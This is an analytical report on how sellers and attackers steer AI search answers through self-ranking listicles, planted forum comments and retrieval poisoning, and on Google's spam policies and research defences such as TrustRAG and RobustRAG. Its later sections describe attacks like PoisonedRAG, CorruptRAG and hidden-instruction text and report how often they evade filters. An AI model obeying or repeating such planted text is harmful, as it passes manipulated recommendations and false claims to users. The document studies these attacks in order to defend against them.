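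### How many citations go to such lists

Most of the figures come from people who sell search advice or software, though their interests conflict. Ray runs a consultancy and works with companies that Google has demoted. Ahrefs, Peec AI and Scrunch sell tools for tracking AI answers, and Grow and Convert makes its money from product lists.

Allsopp asked ChatGPT for 750 recommendations of software, products and agencies, and sorted the 26,283 source links by type of page. "Best" lists on blogs made up 43.8% of the links. This is the best-known figure, but it includes lists by magazines, review sites and competitors. He found far fewer lists published by the recommended company itself. These appeared for 34% of the software questions, 17.2% of the agency questions and 4% of the product questions.

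Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, came closer to measuring the share of citations that such lists get. He examined 232,000 citations of 13,000 lists in answers about software, collected from six AI products between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% went to lists on which the publisher recommended its own product. The rate was just over 10% for Perplexity and Google's AI Mode but 3.6% for ChatGPT. Because Wells sampled the lists that the systems retrieved most, these figures appear to be shares of citations to lists, and the shares of all citations would be lower. His program also counted any list that recommended the publisher's product, whatever its rank. Allsopp, for example, found a property software company that ranked itself seventh.

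Multiplying the two ChatGPT figures gives a rough idea of the overall share:

0.438 × 0.036 = 0.016

That is about 1.6% of sources, though the two samples covered different questions. Allsopp's answers averaged 35 source links each, so even this small share would be enough to put a self-promotional list in a large minority of answers.

Reported declines in citations of lists also need to be compared with changes in total citations. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reported that ChatGPT's citations of lists fell by 30% from December 2025 to January 2026. But ChatGPT's citations of all kinds fell by 22.7% over the same period, so the lists' share fell by only about 9% (0.70 / 0.773 = 0.906). In AI Overviews, citations of lists rose. Wells found no sustained fall in the share of self-promotional lists over the 12 weeks he studied.

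### The losses of January 2026

Allsopp concluded in December 2025 that these lists seemed to have no downside in search rankings or AI citations. Within weeks, several software companies that had published many of them lost much of their visibility in Google. Ray tracked the companies with an index that estimates a website's visibility in search results. The table shows the six sites for which she gave an overall loss, with the number of articles in each site's affected section.

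| Visibility lost | Articles | Self-ranking lists | Lists as share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | about 30,000 | 191 | 0.6% |
| 43% | 2,780 | 228 | 8.2% |
| 42% | 1,980 | 76 | 3.8% |
| 38% | 2,790 | 267 | 9.6% |
| 34% | 7,700 | 340 | 4.4% |
| 29% | 1,700 | 10 | 0.6% |

Grow and Convert calculated the figures in the last column, which are the agency's best argument. (Its own table gives the second loss as 85%, but that was the affected section's share of the site's visibility.) Lists that make up less than 10% of the articles can't account for such losses unless they drew far more than their share of visitors or Google also lowered the rankings of the pages around them. Ray thinks Google judged the sites as a whole. She takes the site with only ten lists as a sign of how heavily Google may weigh them, but that case fits at least as well with another cause.

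The declines had other possible causes. Ray reports that an AI-text detector rated several of the articles she tested as machine-written with full confidence, and that the blogs also used misleading update dates and mass-produced templates. A few sites declined sharply without relying on self-ranking lists. She also started from sites that had declined and looked for what they had in common, so her analysis can't show how many sites with the same kind of list were unharmed. Others saw the same pattern, though. Search Engine Roundtable quotes the consultant Glenn Gabe, who suspected a change to Google's system for assessing reviews. Ray's collection had grown to about 30 sites by mid-March and to more than 40 by June.

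Grow and Convert's counter-evidence consists of six client articles that kept their rankings through January, chosen from a much larger number. The company also says it never presents its clients' articles as ranked lists, so they don't meet Ray's definition. Their steady rankings are therefore compatible with a crackdown on pages that do.

Indig collected the results of 60,000 Google queries in 15 fields for his August 2026 newsletter, "Has Google demoted listicles?", and found a list of some kind in the top ten for 55.1% of them. Among the 2,400 queries he could compare between January and August, the share with a list in first place fell from about 19–20% to 15–16%, and lists also became slightly rarer in the top three. But he estimated that 62% of the lists published by companies that sell something had gained visitors since January, and that the median page had gained 38%.

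Those gains may be overstated. Indig describes the gainers as lists that were performing well in August, which would exclude any page that Google had removed by then. He also couldn't separate companies that ranked themselves first from those that only published a list. As PPC Land points out, his results and Ray's can both be right if Google acted narrowly in January. A narrow action would have hit the sites with the worst practices and let their competitors move up.

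### Cited but not recommended

In June 2026, Ray published a study of how AI Overviews use the self-ranking lists they still cite. She used Claude and an Ahrefs database to retrieve overviews from three dates between April and June for 100 queries of the form "best [category] software". Eighty queries produced an overview. The overviews cited self-ranking lists 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that had published the list. For "best survey software", for example, the overview cited two lists in which Pollfish promoted itself, but it recommended Qualtrics, SurveyMonkey, Google Forms and Typeform, all of which Pollfish had named as alternatives.

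Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reported Ray's later figures in October. Overviews cited self-ranking listicles 38% less, and when they did cite one, they left its publisher out of their recommendations 83% of the time. (The match with Indig's 38% is a coincidence.) If Ray used the same method both times, a cited company's chance of being recommended fell from 31% to 17% in about four months.

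Ray infers that Google has decoupled the pages it cites from the companies it recommends. The list still reaches the model, which uses its descriptions and names but gives less weight to the publisher's claim to be the best. The figures don't prove that Google designed this, because a model that learned in training that SurveyMonkey is well known might recommend it anyway.

The lists may still help their publishers despite an omission rate of 83%, because most small companies would have had little chance of a recommendation without one. Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, describes Scrunch's study of 10,000 pages cited by AI systems. Answers that cited a brand's own list mentioned the brand 39% of the time and recommended it 7% of the time, compared with 19% and 4% otherwise. Brands were therefore recommended nearly twice as often when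 their lists were cited, even though 93% of those answers didn't recommend them. The comparison doesn't establish that the lists caused the difference, since companies that get their lists cited may be better known to begin with.

An experiment by Ahrefs comes closer to showing cause. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes how the company published 34 pages promoting either its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, or its established software, then tracked 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot until the end of May 2026. The pages appeared on five domains. Only one has the company's name in it, so readers could not have identified the seller from the web addresses of the other four.

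After the first planted pages went up, the conference appeared for 72 combinations of question and assistant that had not produced it the week before. In 82% of those new mentions, the answer cited a planted page. For the software, the figure was 6%, because the assistants had plenty of other sources that named it. There was no comparable conference without planted pages, so ordinary publicity may explain some of the gain, but the citations make it likely that the pages caused much of it. The pages worked best where the claim was already plausible. The conference appeared in 66.4% of answers about the best SEO conferences, but in only 15.8% of those about marketing conferences in general.

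Even so, 43% of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference never mentioned the conference. For the software pages, only 11% left out the company. When Ahrefs' tracking tool showed that an assistant had found a conference page without citing it, the share of answers that didn't mention the conference rose to 74%. About a quarter of the citations appeared only once, and the rest appeared intermittently, so a seller who checked when a page was being cited could easily overestimate the effect.

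### Who gains

Established companies gain most from the separation. Ray compared recommended and omitted companies in several categories, and the recommended ones usually had many more links from other websites and more mentions in AI answers. She says there are exceptions and nobody outside Google can be sure of the reason. She believes the lists act as votes for the competitors they name. That goes beyond her evidence, because Salesforce would presumably appear among the best customer-management programs even if no small rival had listed it.

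The change is probably an improvement for the person asking, because an overview that gives little weight to self-praise doesn't have to verify it. But until others write about a small company, the overview treats it the same whether its product is excellent or poor. The GEO paper presented rewriting as a way for small publishers to catch up with large ones, and this change removes part of that advantage.

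It also makes other people's recommendations more valuable. If a company's own list no longer gets it recommended but praise on other websites does, the obvious next step is to buy or exchange that praise. Google would then have given companies a reason to replace a method that readers can see through with ones that they can't.

### Google's message to marketers

Google has said that it knows about weak "best of" lists and "works to combat that kind of abuse" (quoted by Search Engine Land) in Search and Gemini. It has not explained what it changed in January or confirmed that it was targeting the lists.

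On 19 November 2026, Google's marketing account told chief marketing officers that their own content was making them invisible in Search. Southern (2026), in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*, traced the message to an article Google had published on 14 October, which used a generic "Top 10 Things to Consider" post as its example. The complaint was that such a post gives readers nothing new, not that it is biased, since it recommends no product and hides no interest. Southern found no mention of self-promotional "best" lists in the article or in Google's guide to its AI features.

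A company could therefore follow the November advice exactly, deleting its generic posts, and still keep the list on which it ranks itself first. At the start of December 2026, it would have had good reason to expect that list to help it less in AI Overviews than a year earlier, but neither document included advice to remove it.

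## What search companies have done

A search company can reduce an overview's exposure to planted text by keeping a page out of its index, ranking it low, or limiting how much the overview draws on forums or satire. It can also check a draft answer before showing it, which is meant to reduce the influence of any planted text that gets through. For some questions, it can decline to show an overview, or it can label the sources so that readers can judge them.

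Google tells website owners about many of its changes, and the trade press records them. The announcements describe what Google wants its systems to do but rarely include figures on results, so evidence that a change worked comes mostly from outsiders.

### Limits on sources and questions since 2024

After its AI overviews suggested putting glue on pizza and eating rocks in May 2024, Google changed which pages the overviews could use and which questions triggered them. According to the company's list, quoted by 9to5Google, it improved its detection of nonsensical questions, used less satire and humour, and limited user-generated content in answers "that could offer misleading advice". It also restricted overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful, tightened the conditions for health questions, and said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

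Later measurements fit these promises. In the spring 2026 sample collected by Xu and colleagues, overviews linked to much less user-generated content than the first results page did, and few political searches produced an overview. Without a similar sample from before May 2024, nobody can tell how much of this the changes caused. Google also limited forum posts only where their advice might mislead, and did not exclude them even there. A search for good headphones may not meet that condition, although sellers have an obvious reason to plant comments about them.

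In January 2026, Google withdrew some AI overviews after The Guardian found inaccurate information in answers to liver-related searches, according to Gizmodo. This fixes only the answers a journalist happened to find, and a differently worded question may still produce the same claim.

On 24 November 2026, Google published a fuller description of its safeguards, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. As quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google's New Documentation Shows How AI Search Ranks Web Pages*, Google designs its systems not to show an AI response that could pose a safety risk, violate its policies, or "lack reliable consensus". Its examples of missing consensus are breaking news with limited coverage and sensitive "Your Money or Your Life" topics, Google's name for subjects such as health and finance where bad information can do serious harm. Search Engine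 Journal points out that the document explains how Google treats sensitive topics and does not change that treatment.

The rule on breaking news is meant to address one kind of data void. But a lack of consensus is easiest to detect when pages contradict each other, and when a data void contains only one page, there is nothing to contradict it. Several copies of that page would look like consensus. To catch this, Google would have to count independent sources, and its published explanation doesn't cover how it would recognise them. Google would also probably not treat a question about restaurants or hot-dog contests as sensitive.

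Meanwhile, overviews have become more common. Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) reported them on more than 80% of Google searches, including misspelt queries and some with no ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller share, but they sampled only trending queries, so the two figures aren't comparable. An overview on a search with no ordinary results may only suggest a better query. If it answers the question, though, it is the kind of answer that Google's rule on thin coverage is supposed to prevent.

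### The spam policy of May 2026

Google's spam policy lists the practices for which Google may demote or remove a page. Until May 2026, it defined spam as techniques used to deceive users or to manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly". Schwartz, in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, compares this with the 15 May version, which refers to "featuring content prominently" and gives "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. Google called the change a clarification. According to PPC Land (2026), the change added no new rules but explicitly applied the existing ones to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

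"Clarification" fairly describes most cases. Someone who floods the web with fake support pages wants them to rank highly, whether a person or a model reads them. The word fits less well when someone adds a comment to a thread that already ranks first, because the comment doesn't need to raise any page's position. Under the old definition, Google would have had to show that the comment deceived users or fell under its separate rule on user-generated spam. The new wording covers the attempt to change the answer, even if every sentence in the comment is true.

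Several sections of Google's policy match methods that people have used against AI answers. Google counts white text on a white background, a common way to hide instructions to a model, as hidden text abuse. Its section on scams covers sites that give false contact details for a business, like the pages behind the fake cruise hotline. Its rule against creating many sites to hide mass-produced content could apply to a network like Pravda, though Google doesn't name one. The policy has no section on self-ranking lists.

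Google's spam policies don't make clear whether a company will be penalised for buying a mention that contains no link. The rules on link spam forbid buying links that pass ranking credit, but a model can pick up a brand name from a page without a link. PPC Land lists "inauthentic mentions" among the spam policies, although Google's policy page has no section with that name. The sentence PPC Land quotes is only a warning that seeking such mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", not a prohibition. Ray publicly asked whether this covered paid and reciprocal mentions. Google could act against them under its general definition of spam, and it reserves the right to act against any spam it detects.

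The penalties lower a site's rankings or remove it from results, either automatically or through a manual action by a human reviewer. They only make a model less likely to receive a planted page, and a model that does receive one will treat it as before. They also deter only people who have something to lose. A software company depends on its domain, but a scammer can abandon a fake support site and register another, and someone who posts on Reddit risks only an account.

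### Four spam updates

Google enforces the policy partly through spam updates, which are announced changes to its automated detection. In Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*, Ray counts four in 2026 (March, June, August and September), compared with one in all of 2025. Rijo reported that the cycle had shortened to 37 days.

The March update began on the 24th and took 19.5 hours, which PPC Land calls a record. It applied to all languages, and Google didn't say what kind of spam it targeted. The June update, the first after the policy change, had finished by 26 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The September update started on the 24th and took nearly 14 days, longer than any of the three before it, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days*.

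Google's John Mueller described the purpose of such notices as mainly "transparency for site owners", in a reply reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Announces Search Updates For Transparency, Actionable Updates Get Blog Posts* (2026). The notices give little detail, so consultants infer the rest from movements in rankings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) reported one wave of changes from 25 September and another on the 30th, and a later edition identified a probable last wave between 4 and 6 October. These movements don't show whether Google removed any planted text from its AI answers. Ray measured the fall in citations of self-ranking lists, but Google has not tied it to a spam update.

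Google also says that its systems keep search results 99% spam-free. Such a figure can count only the spam that Google recognises, so a planted comment that passes for an honest one would improve the score. It also describes results rather than the claims in AI answers. Even if exactly 1% of results were spam, an overview that drew on eight unrelated results would include at least one spam page with a probability of

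1 − 0.99^8 = 0.077

or nearly 8%. Real spam is unevenly spread, with presumably very little on well-covered questions and more in data voids. An average over all results is therefore a poor guide to the questions that an attacker would choose.

### October's documents and the predicted update

At the start of October 2026, Google rewrote its advice to publishers. Google now says it is "critical" that people check the facts in AI-generated text, including titles and image descriptions, before publishing it. It also explained that its quality raters, the people who score search results, look for effort, originality, skill and accuracy in a page's main content. It now lists mass-produced AI text without oversight as an example of little or no effort. Google also added a description of fake authors as a form of deception, mentioning AI-generated portraits, invented names and false credentials.

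The advice on authors is the most relevant to poisoning, because pages from invented institutions were among the more effective attacks in the tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues. But publishers already know whether their experts are real, so the advice will matter only if Google can detect fake ones. Publishing the advice is not evidence that Google can do this.

Ray took the new documents as a sign that a huge update was coming, because in her experience Google revises its guidance before major changes. She also cited a remark by Google's Gary Illyes that mass-produced content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam. Other consultants, including Glenn Gabe and Marie Haynes, made similar predictions.

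A large update did follow when Google ran a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems, from 10 to 24 November. Google had already run core updates in March and May as well as the four spam updates, so another one before the end of the year was fairly likely. Ray's prediction that it would punish mass-produced AI text and purchased recommendations was less certain, and it is unclear whether the November update was that crackdown. Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces December 2026 Core Update Ahead Of Rollout* (2026) points out that Google's notices for the three core updates gave no focus.

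Outsiders will struggle to work out the November update's effects because Google moved Search to a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a couple of days after the update began. Schwartz (2026) objected in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* that the two changes should not overlap if AI features are as closely tied to ranking as Google says. The first full week after the update also included Black Friday, when people search for different things than usual.

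On the day the November update ended, Google announced another for December. The new update's stated aims are to rank results better for long and complex questions and to improve personalisation, and they do not mention spam. Google told Search Engine Roundtable that it had no date for the update and that it was "not imminent" (*Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update*, 2026). On 2 December, *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026) still described it as upcoming. Because overviews are especially common on long questions, this update could raise or lower exposure more than a spam update would.

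At an event in Zurich on 4 December, Google showed slides about "AI slop", a common term for mass-produced, low-quality AI content. Google said on one slide that Discover, its personalised article feed, had adopted signals from Search that "precisely target AI slop". It also claimed that complaints had "decreased substantially", but gave neither a figure nor a date, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*. These signals would not necessarily detect a carefully written false comment.

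### The European limit on penalties

Google generally assumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain, so a paid article on a respected site can start with an advantage it would not have on its own. In March 2024, Google introduced a policy against publishing outside content on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking. One of its examples is a medical website that hosts a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos". European regulators have restricted one of the penalties that Google uses against this practice.

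News publishers complained that manual actions under this policy cut off a normal source of income, such as sponsored sections and affiliate reviews. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies and allows fines of up to 10% of global annual turnover. Google called the investigation misguided, but on 30 August 2026 it stopped applying these manual actions to results shown to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, notes that the same page can now rank differently depending on where the searcher is.

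Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers" and said the Commission would monitor the replacement, according to Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe*. The policy still applies in a different form, so "repeal" overstates the change. Within the area, Google may treat the outside content as separate from the main site, so the content no longer benefits from the presumption, and casino pages compete with other casino pages. Google says this separation isn't automatic and the pages don't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals. A paid page may therefore keep some of that ranking advantage for a while, though Google hasn't said how long.

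The European change covers only the policy on borrowed reputation, so Google can still take manual action in Europe against hidden text, scams or mass-produced pages. That policy never covered forums and comment sections, which Google lists among the acceptable uses of outside content. The investigation therefore matters more for paid articles on news sites than for planted comments. It also shows that a demotion that protects readers can hurt an honest business, and that a regulator may hold the search company responsible.

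On 17 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a broader duty on Google, requiring it to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in generative AI features. The Polish article *Google zapowiada z wyprzedzeniem grudniową aktualizację wyszukiwarki* (2026) reports that Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it or has refused to let its AI use the publisher's content. Google must also give at least 30 working days' notice of changes for which publishers can prepare. Early notice could also help manipulators, but Google's notice of its December update was too general to be of much use to them.

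### Checks on the answer

Google's November document also says that an AI Overview starts with the ranked results for the query. Google checks that they are relevant and gives the model snippets from them. The model may also run related searches. This description makes it less likely that AI Overviews depend only on FastSearch, the faster system Google uses to ground Gemini. It also means planted text has to reach a snippet, where Zhang and colleagues put it in most of their simulations.

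Before showing a response, Google checks the claims in it against what it calls a range of reliable sources. These include web results, data feeds and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and organisations. The check could work well for a company's telephone number if the Knowledge Graph contains the official one. It would be less useful for a new restaurant, which may not be in the database, or for the claim that one accounting program is better than another, which no database can settle.

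Where only web results are available, whether an answer passes depends largely on what Google means by support. Google uses "corroboration" in its description of how the model writes an answer to mean citing and linking to pages that support the information. A court or a newspaper would normally expect corroboration to come from a second, independent source. If one supporting page is enough, Germain's hot-dog ranking would pass. Google may apply a stricter standard in the final check, but the published description doesn't give a required number of sources or the share of answers that fail.

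Ray raised this doubt in May 2025, before the document appeared. Consultants had found that companies could get into overviews by calling themselves the best, and Ray asked why Google's fact-checking and consensus mechanisms hadn't filtered out the claims. Recommendations based on self-ranking lists later fell, which suggests that the handling of that format has improved, whether through ranking, the final check or a better model.

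### Labels and links

Source labels help readers judge an AI answer but do not change it. In spring 2026, Google brought Preferred Sources, which highlights outlets the reader has chosen, to its AI answers. It also extended its "Highly Cited" label, meant to point readers to original reporting, across Search, according to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*. In October, it moved links higher in AI responses and expanded the carousels that show preferred sources, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*.

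Neither label shows that a claim is true. A preferred source is one the reader already likes, and a page can attract many citations because other sites copied its mistake. But Google has also removed the "AI Overview" label from some overviews, according to Search Engine Roundtable's November report, so readers may not realise that a model wrote the text.

Links mostly help readers who open them. The consultant Nati Elimelech compared ten websites over 30 days and found that people clicked on 2.7% of the links shown in AI features and 7.1% of those in ordinary text search. Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* adds that a logging error undercounted the AI links shown on three of those days, so the true AI rate was probably lower. Ten sites are too few for a general estimate. Readers can learn something from a source's name without clicking, but a name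 like "Reddit" identifies only the platform, not the commenter.

### Video, forums and planted comments

Critics expect manipulators to move wherever enforcement is weakest. If Google discounts a company's own list, the company can pay for a favourable video or arrange forum comments. Google replies that its rules already cover spam on any site that accepts public posts, and that detection improves with time. Its record on link spam supports both sides. Google began with manual penalties for unnatural links, introduced an automated system called Penguin in 2012, and started using its newer SpamBrain system against link spam in December 2022. PPC Land argues from this history that reliable detection of a new tactic takes years. It also reports a commenter's view that the same experience gives Google a head start against fake mentions.

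Comments are a harder problem than links because a good fake can be identical to an honest recommendation. Suppose a forum has 100,000 comments, of which 100 are planted, and a filter catches 90% of the planted ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 planted comments and 999 honest ones, or about 11 honest comments for every planted one. A search company can do better if it looks at the accounts as well as the text, but the forum usually has better records of its accounts.

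Google has partly addressed another objection, that site owners can't see how AI answers use their pages. In June 2026, Search Engine Journal pointed out that there was still no dashboard for this. Since 1 December, Google's Search Console has shown owners how often AI features displayed links to their site and how often people clicked them. Some owners can also see their impression share, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* describes as how often the AI responses for a group of queries included a link to their site.

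These reports don't include the AI answers themselves, so a publisher can learn that an overview linked to its article but not whether the overview misrepresented it. The reports also wouldn't alert Royal Caribbean to a false hotline on someone else's page. The new figures may help manipulators, who can now measure which of their pages appear in AI answers and rewrite the others.

### ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Claude

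Because Copilot relies on Bing's ranking, a penalty in Bing should also reduce exposure in Copilot. In February 2026, Google and Bing both warned publishers against giving AI crawlers a different version of a page from the one people see, which they regard as cloaking, an old spam technique, according to PPC Land. Bing has also tested a results section headed "Recommended by", followed by the recommending company's name. If Microsoft put such a heading on AI answers, readers would see at once when a seller had ranked itself first.

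OpenAI has tested a different kind of label in ChatGPT's product results, such as "best all-rounder" or "best for beginners". Readers can't tell from these labels who judged the products, so it matters more that ChatGPT's sources are sound. OpenAI's reply about the false cruise hotline implies that a scam number can persist after the page that supplied it is gone.

Outside tests of OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic models show how the models behave, but not what the companies' policies are. For example, one Claude model recommended none of the planted products in one test, while a newer one often endorsed invented brands in another. A model's resistance could come from filtering sources, from training the model to discount them, or from accident, and customers would need to know which before relying on it.

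## Technical defences and what they cost

Researchers have tested defences that anyone running a retrieval system could add, whatever the search engine does about spam. Some remove suspicious pages before the model reads them, while others limit how far any one page can change the answer. The second kind can offer mathematical guarantees, but only if honest pages outnumber planted ones.

### Blocking forums

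Zhang and colleagues tried several defences on the research agents they had attacked. The simplest discarded every search result from eight platforms that accept public posts, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This was bound to stop the attack, since all the planted sentences were on those platforms.

To measure the block's effect on the reports, they ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with and without it. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score was 4.26 out of 5 with the block and 4.30 without it. Source diversity also fell slightly, from 0.604 to 0.585.

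Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak support. They explain that their measures are not very sensitive to the mix of sources, because the grade mostly reflects how well the model writes. A report on cancelling Comcast could lose its only first-hand account of how to do it and still read smoothly. The actual loss of quality is therefore unknown, and it may be greater for OmniThink, which retrieves fewer pages. Blocking a list of eight platforms also misses small forums, hacked websites and companies' own "best of" pages.

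### Screening each text

A finer filter would keep the forums and remove only the planted text. One common test uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Some attacks adjust their text word by word until it no longer reads like normal language, and its high perplexity gives it away.

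Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text from the Cornell Tech experiments with 300 ordinary ones of similar length, using perplexity and two related measures. The planted snippets were more predictable on all three, so a filter against high perplexity would have discarded honest comments first. A filter against low perplexity wouldn't help much, because the planted snippet had the lower perplexity in only 67.5% of random pairs of one planted and one honest snippet, compared with 50% by chance. It would also penalise people who write clearly.

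Another option is to have a language model judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many model calls this would add but did not test how well it works. Checking only the pages from the eight platforms would increase an agent's model calls by 7–11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33–61%. A smaller classifier would use less compute per page, but it would need labelled examples of planted and honest posts, and Zhang and colleagues know of no such dataset.

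Jung and colleagues tested a filter based on a language model, and it caught instructions much better than claims. On HotpotQA, simple prompt injection succeeded against it in 28–32% of cases on three open models. CorruptRAG, which uses only a claim that the accepted answer is outdated, succeeded in 71–74%.

### Comparing finished reports

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in the finished reports. For Co-STORM, poisoned and clean reports on the same question had an average cosine similarity of 0.857, while clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged only 0.723. The other two agents showed the same pattern, so a filter that looked for unusual reports would not have detected the poisoning.

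The comparison favours the poisoned reports because each one answers the same question as its clean counterpart. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a fairer baseline. But a planted recommendation changes only a sentence or two of a long report, and in real use there is no clean version to compare it with. The test measured only overall similarity, so checks on particular claims, such as whether a recommended restaurant exists, might still work.

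### Removing documents that cluster together

TrustRAG defends against attacks that plant several similar documents. Jung and colleagues describe it as first removing groups of documents whose embeddings are unusually close together, then removing documents that conflict with what the model learned in training. It works well against PoisonedRAG, whose texts all contain the target question. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded against TrustRAG in only about 8% of cases.

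Jung and colleagues then tested TrustRAG without an attack, using Llama 3.1 8B and two question sets, HotpotQA and NeoQA. The model can answer many HotpotQA questions without retrieved documents, but it needs them for NeoQA, whose questions are about fictional events.

| Test set | Accuracy without retrieval | With retrieval | With retrieval and TrustRAG | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
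| NeoQA | 3.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 91.5% |
| HotpotQA | 37.2% | 49.1% | 43.7% | 12.8% |

On NeoQA, retrieval raised accuracy by 25.9 percentage points, but TrustRAG kept only 2.5 of those points. On HotpotQA, it kept 6.5 of the 11.9 points that retrieval had added, a loss that is small relative to total accuracy but nearly half of the gain from retrieval. Jung and colleagues tried other thresholds for how close documents must be to count as a cluster, but accuracy on NeoQA never rose above 12.6%.

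Honest pages about the same event also resemble each other, and a model can't confirm an event that is absent from its training data. Either fact could explain why the filter removed so much. Questions about breaking news and new products are more like NeoQA than HotpotQA, and search engines are most useful for these questions.

TrustRAG reduced the success of CamoDocs, Jung and colleagues' own attack, but accuracy on HotpotQA during the attack was 33.8%, lower than the model achieved without retrieval. These results come from one small model and from researchers presenting their own attack. A larger model might lose less accuracy on HotpotQA because it has learned more facts in training, but that wouldn't help it answer questions about fictional events.

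### Voting on the answer

A different approach is to have the model answer the question separately from each page, after which the system combines the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such defence, RobustRAG. A planted page can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't affect how the model reads the others.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten pages, of which seven support answer A and three support answer B. An attacker who replaces one of the A pages with a page for B leaves A ahead by 6 to 4. An attacker who replaces two produces a 5–5 tie. In general, if A has a votes and B has b, and the attacker replaces r of the A pages, A stays ahead only if

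a − b > 2r

Here the lead is 4, so A is safe against one replacement but not two. This holds whatever text the planted pages contain, because each page has only one vote. The guarantee therefore also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which testing against known attacks can't rule out.

On the web, an attacker usually adds pages instead of choosing which ones to replace, and each new page pushes the lowest-ranked one out of the top ten. If the two lowest pages support B, two planted pages for B just replace them, and A still wins 7 to 3. Xiang and colleagues allow for this by counting the votes of the pages that would remain and checking whether A's lead among them is larger than the number of planted pages.

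Votes are easy to count on a multiple-choice question, but "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. One method extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing any of the pages. The other method chooses each word as the model writes, by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to each candidate word when reading each page separately. A probability can't exceed 1, so no page can add more than 1 to a word's total. If the two highest totals are too close, the system can use the word that the model would have chosen without any pages.

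Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on pages from Google Search, with 100 questions from each question set. They report certified accuracy, the share of questions the system provably answers correctly whatever an attacker puts on one of ten pages, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. For Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, certified accuracy was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions and 26–38% on questions with short free-text answers.

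RobustRAG usually reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. With Mistral 7B and keywords, it answered 71% of the short questions about recent news correctly, against 69% for the same model without the defence. Only 38% of the answers were certified, but the others were not necessarily easy to change. In tests, accuracy with RobustRAG was 72% under both prompt injection and poisoning, while without it accuracy fell to 5% under prompt injection and 16% under poisoning. The defence reduced quality more in longer texts. For short biographies, a language model's rating of Mistral's answers fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version of RobustRAG. Keywords preserve a name or date better than the contents of a paragraph.

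The proof assumes a limit on the number of planted pages. Certified accuracy falls as that number rises, and reaches zero with five planted pages out of ten. Jung and colleagues planted enough documents to outnumber the genuine ones in the results, and the PoisonedRAG attack then succeeded against RobustRAG in 47–53% of cases on HotpotQA. The vote also counts every page as an independent source, so a claim that other websites have copied gets several votes.

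Answering from one page at a time also doesn't work for questions that require combining facts from several pages, which Xiang and colleagues left for later work. But keeping pages separate should stop attacks like InceptionRAG, which spreads a false claim over two documents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed InceptionRAG, proposed a defence called HODOR that isolates documents for this reason.

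### No honest votes in a data void

RobustRAG's guarantee does not help when no trustworthy page answers the question. Suppose the seller of a new supplement wrote the only page about it. The system retrieves that page and nine others, but the model can only answer "I don't know" from those nine, and RobustRAG ignores those answers. The final answer then comes from the seller's page alone.

The keyword method has the same problem. In Xiang and colleagues' settings for short answers, the number of answers that must contain a keyword is

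the smaller of n/5 and 3

where n is the number of pages that yielded an answer. If all ten pages yield one, a keyword has to appear in two answers, so a single planted page can't get a new keyword through. If five or fewer pages yield one, a single appearance is enough. Xiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for small n so that the filter wouldn't remove every keyword, but this also lets in the seller's claim.

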